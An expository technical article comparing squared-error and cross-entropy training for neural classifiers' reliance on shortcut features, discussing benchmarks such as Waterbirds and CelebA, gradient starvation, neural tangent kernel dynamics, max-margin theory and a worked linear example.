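# Does training with squared error instead of cross-entropy change a neural network's reliance on shortcut features?

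## Shortcut features and the two losses

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained classifier to rely on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. A common example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against forest. A standard image network, trained in the standard way to tell the two kinds of bird apart, classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly on average. In its worst combination of bird and background, it classified only 60.0% correctly, where random guessing would get about 50%.

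A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, but squared error, the loss used in ordinary least-squares regression, also works. The question is whether a network trained with squared error relies less on the background than one trained with cross-entropy, everything else being equal.

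Researchers disagree about whether the choice of loss changes a network's reliance on shortcut features. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that gradient training on cross-entropy is itself a cause of shortcut learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derive a preference for shortcuts in linear networks that minimise squared error in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, and conclude that the mechanism Puli and colleagues describe is not the only major one.

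### Features, groups and accuracy

In Waterbirds, the background is the shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The bird is the core feature, which defines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. Papers also call shortcut features "spurious" or "biased", and core features "stable" or "invariant".

Ordinary testing cannot distinguish a network that uses a shortcut feature from one that uses the intended feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy task of separating stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location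 instead of shape. Both rules fit images with the original layout, so only out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a different distribution than the training data, can tell them apart. Shortcut research usually measures it on data in which the link between shortcut and label is broken or reversed.

The shortcut agrees with the label on the majority group of training examples and disagrees with it on the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use this definition with a label and a shortcut that each take the values ±1. They note that in the extreme case, a predictor that outputs the shortcut has accuracy 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. In Waterbirds the minority is about 5% of the training set, so a rule that used only the background would score about 95% on data with similar group proportions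 and 50% on a test set with balanced backgrounds.

A finer division treats each combination of label and shortcut value as its own group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. It matters because average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracy by the training proportions. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land would therefore lose just over one percentage point of average accuracy.

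Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with training settings. In the same study, standard training reached 21.3% on the worst Waterbirds group with a strong penalty on the size of the weights, and 6.7% with early stopping. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of the learning rate and similar hyperparameters, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and got 85.5% from standard training of the same kind of network. None of these differences involved a change of loss. An experiment that compares two losses but tunes one more carefully could easily produce a gap this large from the tuning alone.

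### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. For Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues count 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Their table swaps land and water, so the assignment of counts to groups here follows Sagawa and colleagues.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both. The supposed shortcut, which links women with blond hair, gives the wrong answer for the largest group, the 71,629 women without blond hair. The split into majority and minority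 groups therefore fits Waterbirds better than CelebA. Both datasets remain in regular use. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), for instance, used them in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* to look for the layers in which shortcut learning happens, and found it spread across the whole network.

Colored MNIST adds colour to a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the name covers tasks both with and without label noise. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the original in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Its labels depend on whether the digit is below 5, but a random 25% of them are flipped. Each image is then coloured red or green so that colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test time. A network trained to minimise its error reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test.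 Lim and colleagues use a version without label noise, in which the digit always determines the label, colour matches it 95% of the time in training, and the test set is balanced.

CivilComments is the only text dataset of the four, with about 450,000 comments on online articles. In the version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic. Each comment also has labels for whether it mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The shortcut is the mention of an identity. In the training counts of Idrissi and colleagues, 16.4% of the comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Combining the eight identities with the two toxicity labels gives sixteen groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

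### Loss and gradient

Write the label as y = +1 or y = −1. The network's raw output for an input is a single number f, the logit. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its distance from zero the confidence. The product yf is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The two losses, and their gradients with respect to the logit, are:

- Cross-entropy: log(1 + exp(−yf)), with gradient −y/(1 + exp(yf)).
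- Squared error: (f − y)², with gradient 2(f − y).

Because y² = 1, squared error equals (1 − yf)², so both losses depend only on the margin yf. A training step raises the logit when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. For an example with label +1, the values are as follows.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | Its gradient | Squared error | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
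| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.047 | 4 | +4 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 25 | +10 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so more confidence in the correct answer always lowers the loss, though by less and less as the gradient shrinks towards zero. Squared error is lowest at a margin of 1. Beyond that point its gradient is positive, so gradient descent reduces the margin, and a correct answer with margin 3 has the same loss as a wrong answer with margin −1.

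This difference is why squared error might reduce reliance on the shortcut. A network that relies on the shortcut has large margins on the majority group and small or negative ones on the minority. Cross-entropy can keep falling despite that spread as long as every margin keeps growing, whereas squared error is zero only if all margins equal 1. However, at a logit of zero (the first row of the table), the gradients are −y/2 for cross-entropy and −2y for squared error. They differ only by a factor of four, which a change in step size cancels. A network whose outputs start near zero therefore begins training in almost the same direction under both losses.

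### The ideal classifier is the same

Suppose the training data were unlimited and the model could represent any function. For a given input, let η be the probability that the label is +1. The expected loss is η times the loss for label +1 plus (1 − η) times the loss for label −1, and the best logit is the one at which the derivative of this sum is zero. For squared error the condition is

2η(f − 1) + 2(1 − η)(f + 1) = 0, which gives f = 2η − 1.

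For cross-entropy it is

−η/(1 + exp(f)) + (1 − η)/(1 + exp(−f)) = 0, which gives f = log(η/(1 − η)).

Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, list both solutions. An input with η = 0.9 gets the logit 0.8 under squared error and about 2.2 under cross-entropy. The scales differ, but both formulas rise with η and cross zero at η = 0.5, so they classify every input identically, and either logit determines the probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice of loss therefore makes no difference to shortcut use. Any difference has to come from finite data, a restricted model or the path that training takes.

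Whether this shared ideal classifier uses the shortcut depends on the core feature. If the core feature determines the label, as Puli and colleagues assume for Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut adds no information once the core feature is known, and the ideal classifier ignores it. Even then, squared error reaches its minimum at a logit of exactly ±1, while cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite logit.

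If the core feature is imperfect, the ideal classifier uses the shortcut too. The original Colored MNIST is a case where the arithmetic is easy. Pool the two parts of the training data equally, so that colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit 75%. For an image whose digit points to +1 and whose colour points to −1, the probability of +1 is

(0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 0.35.

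The ideal logit is about −0.31 under squared error and −0.64 under cross-entropy, so the ideal prediction follows the colour under both losses. A classifier that follows the colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. Switching between the two losses cannot fix this, because a network that did not follow colour would be further from the minimum of either loss. The version without label noise is a fairer test of the losses.

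*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a network relies on a shortcut and subtracts the reliance of the optimal classifier for the same data, so not all shortcut use counts as a fault. The loss can influence only this excess. The paper also separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it from the input, and finds that a network can rely on a sufficiently easy feature over a more predictive one.

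### Finite data, restricted models and the path of training

Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Many different parameter settings can then fit the training set perfectly but give different predictions on new inputs. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst test group. It had fitted the exceptions in a way that did not generalize to new ones. The loss may determine which perfect fit a network learns, since the training data do not. In linear models, cross-entropy leads towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

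The two losses lead a restricted model to different solutions even with unlimited data. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) shows that a model unable to represent the true probabilities converges to the best available approximation, and that each loss defines "best" differently. Squared error penalizes four times the squared gap between the true and estimated probabilities, so estimating 0.59 when the true probability is 0.50 gets the same penalty, 0.032, as estimating 0.90 when it is 0.99. Under cross-entropy, the penalties are 0.016 and 0.071. Cross-entropy therefore puts more weight on inputs whose label is nearly certain. Whether that helps or hurts the minority group depends on which inputs the model cannot fit.

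The usual tool for studying the path of training is the neural tangent kernel, written K(x, x′), which measures how far a training step on one example x′ changes the output on another example x. Formally it is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to the parameters. In very small steps the output at x changes at a rate proportional to

−Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) gᵢ,

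where the sum runs over the training examples and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of example i. As Lim and colleagues explain, the kernel stays constant during training when the network is extremely wide, and the network then behaves like a linear model. In that setting the architecture and the inputs enter only through K, and the loss only through the gᵢ, the quantities in the gradient columns of the table. If two photographs share a forest background and K between them is large, a step on one moves the output on the other, whatever the birds. The loss determines how long such steps continue and how strong they are. Under cross-entropy they fade as the majority examples become easy, and with them can fade the signal for learning the core feature, an effect known as gradient starvation.

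### Class labels and real-valued targets

Squared error has two uses in this literature. The first is to replace cross-entropy on class labels, with the labels treated as numeric targets (+1 and −1, or 1 and 0). This is a practical option. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) found that standard networks for language, speech and vision did about as well or better with squared error, except for a slight edge for cross-entropy in vision. This use allows a clean comparison of the two losses, since the data, network and task can stay the same while the loss changes.

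Squared error's other role is regression, where the target is a real number. *WILDS* includes PovertyMap, a task in which a model estimates a household wealth index from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. Cross-entropy does not apply here unless the target is first divided into classes, so the two losses can't be swapped directly. The target also carries more information than a class label. A background can separate two kinds of bird almost perfectly, but a shortcut feature in satellite images may explain only a small part of the variation in a wealth index. The network would then have to find other features to reduce its loss further.

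A model that avoids shortcuts in regression is therefore weak evidence about squared error on class labels, but one that relies on them shows that squared error does not prevent shortcut reliance in general. In a small example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X₁ produces a target Y with some noise, and Y produces a second variable X₂ with noise of variance 1. X₂ is the shortcut, since it predicts Y well as long as the relation between Y and X₂ holds. When X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, least squares puts a weight of 10/11 on the shortcut and 1/11 on the cause.

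## Theory of training: how each loss divides learning between features

Much of the theoretical case against cross-entropy rests on gradient starvation. If a network learns the background in Waterbirds before it learns the bird, the background alone gives most training photographs a positive margin, and their cross-entropy gradients shrink. These photographs are also most of the network's examples of birds, so most of the remaining signal about birds comes from the few photographs with a misleading background. The network keeps learning about birds, but slowly, and training may end before it has learned enough.

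Squared-error gradients also shrink as an example approaches its target, so it is not obvious that changing the loss would help.

### From rare features to weak features

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term and proved a first version of the effect. They considered a network with one hidden layer and a class in which every example contains a feature x₁, while only a fraction r also contains a second feature x₂. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the first. Training stops once the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under their assumptions, an input that contains only x₂ then gets a probability of at most

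1 / (1 + exp(−r log((1 − δ)/δ))).

The weight on x₂ grows at a rate proportional to r/(1 + exp(s)), where r is the fraction of the class that contains x₂ and s is the combined score from both features. As the score from x₁ rises, the weight on x₂ almost stops growing. If a tenth of the class contains x₂ and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence from x₂ alone is at most 72%. If only a hundredth contains it, the limit is 52%, barely better than a guess, even though x₂ identifies the class perfectly.

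This theorem is about rare features, but a core feature such as the bird is present in every image, so rarity can't be what slows its learning. The paper's experiment is closer to shortcut learning. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of pet photographs, then trained a standard network to tell the animals apart. It classified 100% of similarly altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. Because brightness predicted the label perfectly in training, there were no minority examples to encourage the network to learn other features. The network could have minimized any loss using brightness alone, so the result does not show that cross-entropy was at fault.

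Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, moved from how often a feature occurs to how strong it is. They study a network so wide that its output is a linear function of its parameters. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters, one row per training example, and multiply each row by the example's label. A singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, splits the result into orthogonal directions, which the paper calls features. The strength of feature j is its singular value sⱼ, and the entry Uᵢⱼ gives the weight of feature j in example i. The network's response to feature j is the weighted sum of the margins,

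zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ yᵢfᵢ.

Feature i starves feature j if making feature i stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature j. Formally, dzⱼ\*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, where sᵢ² measures the strength of feature i and zⱼ\* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training.

The paper's Theorem 2 proves that this happens with two features, of which the first is stronger. Besides the linear approximation, it assumes:

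- The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Without weight decay the logits could grow forever and training would have no finite end point.
- The matrix U is close to the identity. Feature 1 belongs almost entirely to one example (or block of examples) and feature 2 to another, with a small overlap δ between them.

Under these conditions dz₂\*/d(s₁²) is negative. The proof rewrites the loss using one variable αᵢ per example, which equals the size of that example's gradient, 1/(1 + exp(yᵢfᵢ)). At the end of training, zⱼ\* is proportional to sⱼ² Σᵢ Uᵢⱼαᵢ. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margin of the second example through the overlap, so α₂ falls, and the response to feature 2 falls too because it depends mainly on α₂. The effect disappears if there is no overlap. Despite its name, the theorem describes only the end of regularized training,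 not how the gradients change during it.

Pezeshki and colleagues also show the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points in a standard toy problem called two moons. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line just fits between them, the network separates them using the horizontal coordinate alone. Its training loss is close to zero, but the boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

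Their remedy, spectral decoupling, did bring it back. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. In the linearized model, this removes the interaction between the αᵢ, so each example converges independently of the others and all reach the same margin. Intuitively, the network can reduce the loss on a difficult example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Greater confidence in the old feature also raises the logits of all the examples that it already classifies correctly, so the penalty discourages it.

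Puli and colleagues object that the theorem's assumption about U fails even in a very simple task. If each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, any two examples must be nearly orthogonal, with an inner product close to zero. In their task, an input consists of a shortcut 10z, a core feature y and a few hundred coordinates of random noise. Two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus a noise term that is as often positive as negative. With 298 noise coordinates, the inner product of an example with itself is only about 400, so 101 is not a small overlap. The theorem therefore can't explain why spectral decoupling still fixes shortcut reliance in this task. Puli and colleagues attribute the fix to the equal margins instead.

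The objection limits where the theorem applies more than it undermines the mechanism, because cross-entropy gradients shrink on confidently classified examples in any task. It is still unclear how much this matters when many examples share the same shortcut, as they usually do.

### Squared error: independent directions

Under squared error, the training of a very wide network has an exact solution. Let e be the list of errors f − y on the training examples, and K the neural tangent kernel evaluated on every pair of them. In very small steps, e changes at the rate −ηKe, where η is the step size with constant factors absorbed. The matrix K has orthogonal eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ, and the part of the error along an eigenvector shrinks as

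exp(−ηλt).

Under squared error, the network learns each direction at its own speed, and progress along one does not affect the others. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) derived this solution in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and Lim and colleagues start from it to analyze shortcuts. Cross-entropy replaces the error f − y with −y/(1 + exp(yf)), which is not linear in the logit, so progress along one direction changes the gradients along all the others.

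The directions are learned independently but at different speeds. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove that a wide enough network with enough data first learns the part of the target that lies along directions with large eigenvalues. Parts with small eigenvalues take longer and require more examples and a wider network. Jacot and colleagues note that stopping early fits the large-eigenvalue directions and leaves the others mostly unfitted. They present this as an advantage because the slow directions are typically noisier. But when a shortcut is strong, the core feature can lie along a slow direction.

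### A worked example

Take the linear task of Puli and colleagues without its noise coordinates. The input has two parts, a shortcut 10z and a core feature y. The value z is ±1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the core feature always equals the label. The model is f = 10w₁z + w₂y. The covariance matrix of the two inputs is

[[100, 8], [8, 1]],

where the 8 is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1). Its eigenvalues are about 100.6 and 0.36, and the kernel on the training examples has the same two, multiplied by the number of examples. The fast direction is almost the shortcut itself, with a small admixture of the core feature. The weights that minimize squared error are (0, 1), since the core feature alone fits every label exactly.

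Training starts from zero weights. Once the model has learned the fast direction, the shortcut contributes about 0.80 to the score and the core feature 0.006. The model then misclassifies every minority example, with an error of about 1.8, while majority examples have errors of about 0.2. These errors cancel in the gradient for the shortcut's weight, because the majority is 90% of the data and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. They add up in the gradient for the core feature's weight, because increasing it reduces the error on both groups. The core feature's weight therefore keeps growing, and as the core feature accounts for more of the score, the shortcut's weight falls back towards zero. This second stage is about 280 times slower than the first, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

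With a step size of 0.005 on the squared error (f − y)², averaged over the data, the contributions and margins develop as follows.

| Step | Shortcut contributes | Core feature contributes | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1,300 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

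A model trained with squared error therefore learns the shortcut first and unlearns it later, so the stopping time is critical. Until step 163, the model gets every minority example wrong and its accuracy on data like the training set stays at exactly 90%. Someone who saw that accuracy had levelled off might stop training before then, although the loss was still falling.

On these data, cross-entropy behaves more like squared error than we would expect from the starvation argument. Its first step is in the same direction, and the shortcut's contribution to the logit climbs to just under 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. At that point the gradient on the core feature's weight has dropped to about 36% of its starting value, the same fraction as under squared error. In general, if the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p, fitting the shortcut reduces the core feature's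 gradient to 4p(1 − p) of its starting value under either loss. At the 95% agreement of Waterbirds, that would be 19%.

The two losses behave differently after this point. Cross-entropy has an eighth of squared error's maximum curvature, so it can take steps eight times as large. Even with these larger steps, it needs about 250 steps to classify the minority examples correctly, compared with 163 for squared error. Under cross-entropy, the core feature's contribution then keeps growing, ever more slowly, while the shortcut's settles at about 1.1 and never returns to zero. Both models end up classifying everything correctly, even if the shortcut's link to the label reverses. In this small example, squared error is faster and discards the shortcut more completely, but both losses learn the same feature first. Noise coordinates, which let a model memorize the minority examples, can change the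 end point of cross-entropy training, and max-margin theory applies to that case.

The early preference for the shortcut also appears in a nonlinear network trained with squared error. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) divides early training into two phases, and in both the network behaves approximately like a linear model. In the first phase, the network's outputs separate the majority group from the minority group if the shortcut correlates strongly with the label and has a larger magnitude than the core feature. In the second, as the linear approximation converges, the outputs separate the groups if the shortcut has less noise relative to its signal than the core feature does. The network starts to learn nonlinear functions only after these two phases. So if squared error has an advantage over cross-entropy,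 it must come later in training.

### The conjecture that squared error avoids starvation

In an appendix, Pezeshki and colleagues discuss why one should not simply use squared error for classification, and the main obstacle they see is choosing the target. Squared error pushes the network's score for every cat image towards the same value, but some cats look more typical than others, and there is no obvious reason for the network to be equally confident about all of them. Their own method had a version of this problem. For CelebA they penalized the squared distance of the logits from a target instead of from zero, and tuning that target separately for each class gave 0.44 for one and 2.5 for the other.

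They then cite the comparison by Hui and Belkin as evidence that models trained with squared error are more robust, and conjecture that the reason is "a lack of gradient starvation". The conjecture has two parts, and one of them is easy to check. Replace cross-entropy with squared error in their linearized model, and keep weight decay with coefficient μ. Minimizing ½ Σᵢ (1 − yᵢfᵢ)² + (μ/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for the parameters, gives

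zⱼ\* = sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + μ) × Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ.

This formula does not include the strength of the other features, so if s₁ changes while U stays the same, the response to feature 2 does not change. By the paper's definition, squared error has no gradient starvation in this setting, for any U and any number of features.

It is harder to tell whether this makes a network rely less on shortcuts, because the features in the definition are directions in the gradient matrix, which need not match anything a person would call a feature. In the worked example, the fast direction mixes the shortcut with a little of the core feature. Making the shortcut stronger, for example 20z instead of 10z, changes the directions as well as their strengths, and slows learning of the core feature under squared error too.

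A model can also fail to learn a useful feature when the features lie in independent directions. In the task with the common feature x₁ and the rarer x₂, both of unit size, a linear model trained with squared error fits the first class to a target of 1. Some examples contain both features and others only x₁, so the only exact fit gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. The model therefore gives a score of zero to an input with only x₂. Squared error favours whatever combination of features fits all the targets exactly. This helps when the core feature determines the label and the shortcut does not, as in the worked example, but it doesn't protect against a shortcut that is just as reliable in training, such as the brightness of the cats and dogs.

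Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation is not always harmful. If the features learned first also hold at test time, ignoring the weaker ones can protect a network from overfitting. A loss that encourages the network to use more features would not improve performance in that case and might worsen it.

### A nonlinear network under cross-entropy

The linearized theory leaves out changes in a network's internal features during training, which are a major part of how real networks learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a case that includes these changes. The inputs are lists of d values, each ±1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it depends on whether the first two values differ. This relation is called XOR, and no linear function can represent it. The third value, x₃, is a linear shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction q of examples. A two-layer network with ReLU units (which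 output zero for negative inputs) starts with small weights and trains on fresh examples at every step. It uses logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes.

The proof follows the network through three phases.

1. In Phase Ia, which is very short, the output weight of each hidden unit comes to have the same sign as that unit's weight on the shortcut.
2. In Phase Ib, this alignment makes the shortcut weights grow exponentially. By the end, the network's prediction is simply x₃. The XOR weights grow at a similar relative rate, but they receive a far smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. Nothing is suppressing them yet.
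3. In Phase II, which takes up most of training, the majority examples have large positive margins and the minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. The gradients on the majority shrink and the shortcut grows more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights falls off exponentially with the margin.

Phase II is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the minority is very small, with q well below 1/log d, this starvation lasts so long that the network still gets nearly every minority example wrong after training on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

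With a larger, fixed minority, the minority's errors eventually stop the growth of the shortcut and then reverse it. In simulations with 100 input values, some hidden units begin to pick up XOR around step 500, and the network goes on to classify both groups correctly. It still retains the shortcut, because only some hidden units specialize in XOR while others continue to encode the shortcut. The proof for this case covers only an idealized single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q). The rate is about 0.40 with a 10% minority (q = 0.1) and about 0.09 with a 1% minority, so a tenfold smaller minority slows learning more than fourfold. The factor 2q(1 − q) is the average size of the cross-entropy gradients that remain once the model's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability. With q = 0.1 it is 0.18, the same quantity that drives the core feature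 in the worked example.

The theorem does not cover squared error, because its proof uses the logistic loss throughout. Parts of the argument would probably carry over. Phase I approximates the loss by a straight line around an output of zero, where the slopes of the two losses differ only by a constant factor, so a network trained with squared error should also learn the shortcut first. Phase II relies on gradients that fade exponentially as the majority margin grows, whereas squared error stops increasing a margin once it reaches 1. But a very small minority would be a problem for squared error as well, because the average error remaining after the network has fitted the shortcut is 4q(1 − q), which also goes to zero with q. Whether a network trained with squared error would learn XOR sooner in this model is an open question that would require a separate analysis of Phase II.

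## Theory of the final solution: largest margin against exact fit

If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, squared error leads to finite weights, while under cross-entropy the weights never stop growing. Their direction still converges, and much of the theory that attributes shortcut learning to cross-entropy is about this direction.

### Where long training leads

Data are linearly separable if a linear model can give every training example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy then produces weights of the form

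w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the max-margin solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, while the first term keeps growing. The direction of the weights therefore tends to the direction of ŵ, whatever the starting point, and for a linear model the direction alone determines the predicted classes.

This happens because an example with a large margin m has a gradient of about exp(−m). An example with a margin of 10 therefore has a gradient about 22,000 times larger than one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, these ratios increase until only the examples with the smallest margins (the support vectors) affect training. The weights then become a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients, the condition that defines the max-margin solution.

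The argument depends more on the tail of the loss than on its exact form. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows the same limit for a large family of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. The optimizer matters too. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, can change the limit, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam reaches a similar one.

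For squared error the corresponding result is older and simpler. If some weights fit every target exactly, gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest such weights, the minimum-norm interpolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the two results as parallel, since each picks one solution out of infinitely many that make no training errors. Written side by side, they differ in a single symbol:

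- Cross-entropy: minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example i.
- Squared error: minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ = 1 for every example i.

The inequality allows larger margins on the majority group than on the minority, and the equality does not.

Standard bounds guarantee low test error for predictors with a large margin, provided the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) therefore uses the max-margin limit to explain why trained classifiers generalize, and researchers usually consider this limit an advantage of cross-entropy. However, the bounds do not apply when the shortcut's link to the label reverses between training and testing.

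### Geometric skew: the minority is cheap to fit

A preference for large margins does not automatically lead to shortcut learning. In the linear task from the worked example above, the core feature equals the label and the shortcut is ±B. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that the max-margin solution of this task ignores the shortcut, however strongly it correlates with the label. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. Adding weight to the shortcut would raise the majority's margins but lower the minority's, so the core weight would have to grow to keep the minority's margins at 1. This holds for a minority of any size, because one minority example imposes the same constraint as a thousand.

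Trained classifiers nevertheless use shortcuts in tasks where the core feature determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for a cause that the small example leaves out, and first found that real core features become harder to fit as the number of examples grows. They split images of handwritten digits into two classes, the first five digits and the last five, and converted each image into many random nonlinear features so that a linear model could separate the classes. The norm of the max-margin solution grew with the number of training images. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images, but they report the growth as an observation without explaining it.

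This growth makes a small minority cheap to fit. A model that uses only core features needs large weights, because it has to classify every training image with them. Alternatively, it can classify the majority with the shortcut and use the core features mainly for the minority. The second option has a smaller norm, so it is closer to the max-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in norms a geometric skew. Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority from core features alone, divided by the norm needed to classify all the examples that way. For a shortcut with values ±1, and leaving out small correction terms, their first theorem bounds the shortcut's weight by

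1 − 2√r ≤ weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.6. That is enough to misclassify any majority example whose margin was 1. If r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The ratio falls as the minority shrinks, so a stronger correlation should lead to more reliance. When Nagarajan and colleagues added a shortcut to the digits and reversed it at test time, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose, as expected.

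### Statistical skew: cross-entropy is slow to forget

Their second cause operates even where the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, because gradient descent takes so long to get there. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and its limit falls only like 1/log t. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the simplest case exactly, using the loss exp(−yf), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. For a shortcut of ±1 that agrees with the label with probability p, and very small steps from zero, the weights at time t are:

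- shortcut: ½ log[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]
- core feature: ½ log[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The shortcut's weight rises to ½ log(p/(1 − p)) and stays there. With p = 0.9 this is 1.10, the value where the shortcut's contribution settled under cross-entropy in the worked example. The core feature's weight grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so the shortcut's relative importance falls toward zero extremely slowly.

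With squared error on the same data, the shortcut's weight is ½[exp(−4(1 − p)t) − exp(−4pt)]. This goes to zero exponentially, while the core feature's weight goes to 1. The table below gives the shortcut's weight as a percentage of the core feature's weight for p = 0.9.

| Training time t | Exponential loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 10 | 46% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0% |
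| 1,000,000 | 8% | 0% |

At t = 1,000,000 the exponential loss is about one millionth, and nobody would train that far. In this example the leftover weight on the shortcut causes no errors by itself, because the core feature always outweighs the shortcut. It can cause errors if the shortcut becomes stronger or the core feature becomes weaker at test time.

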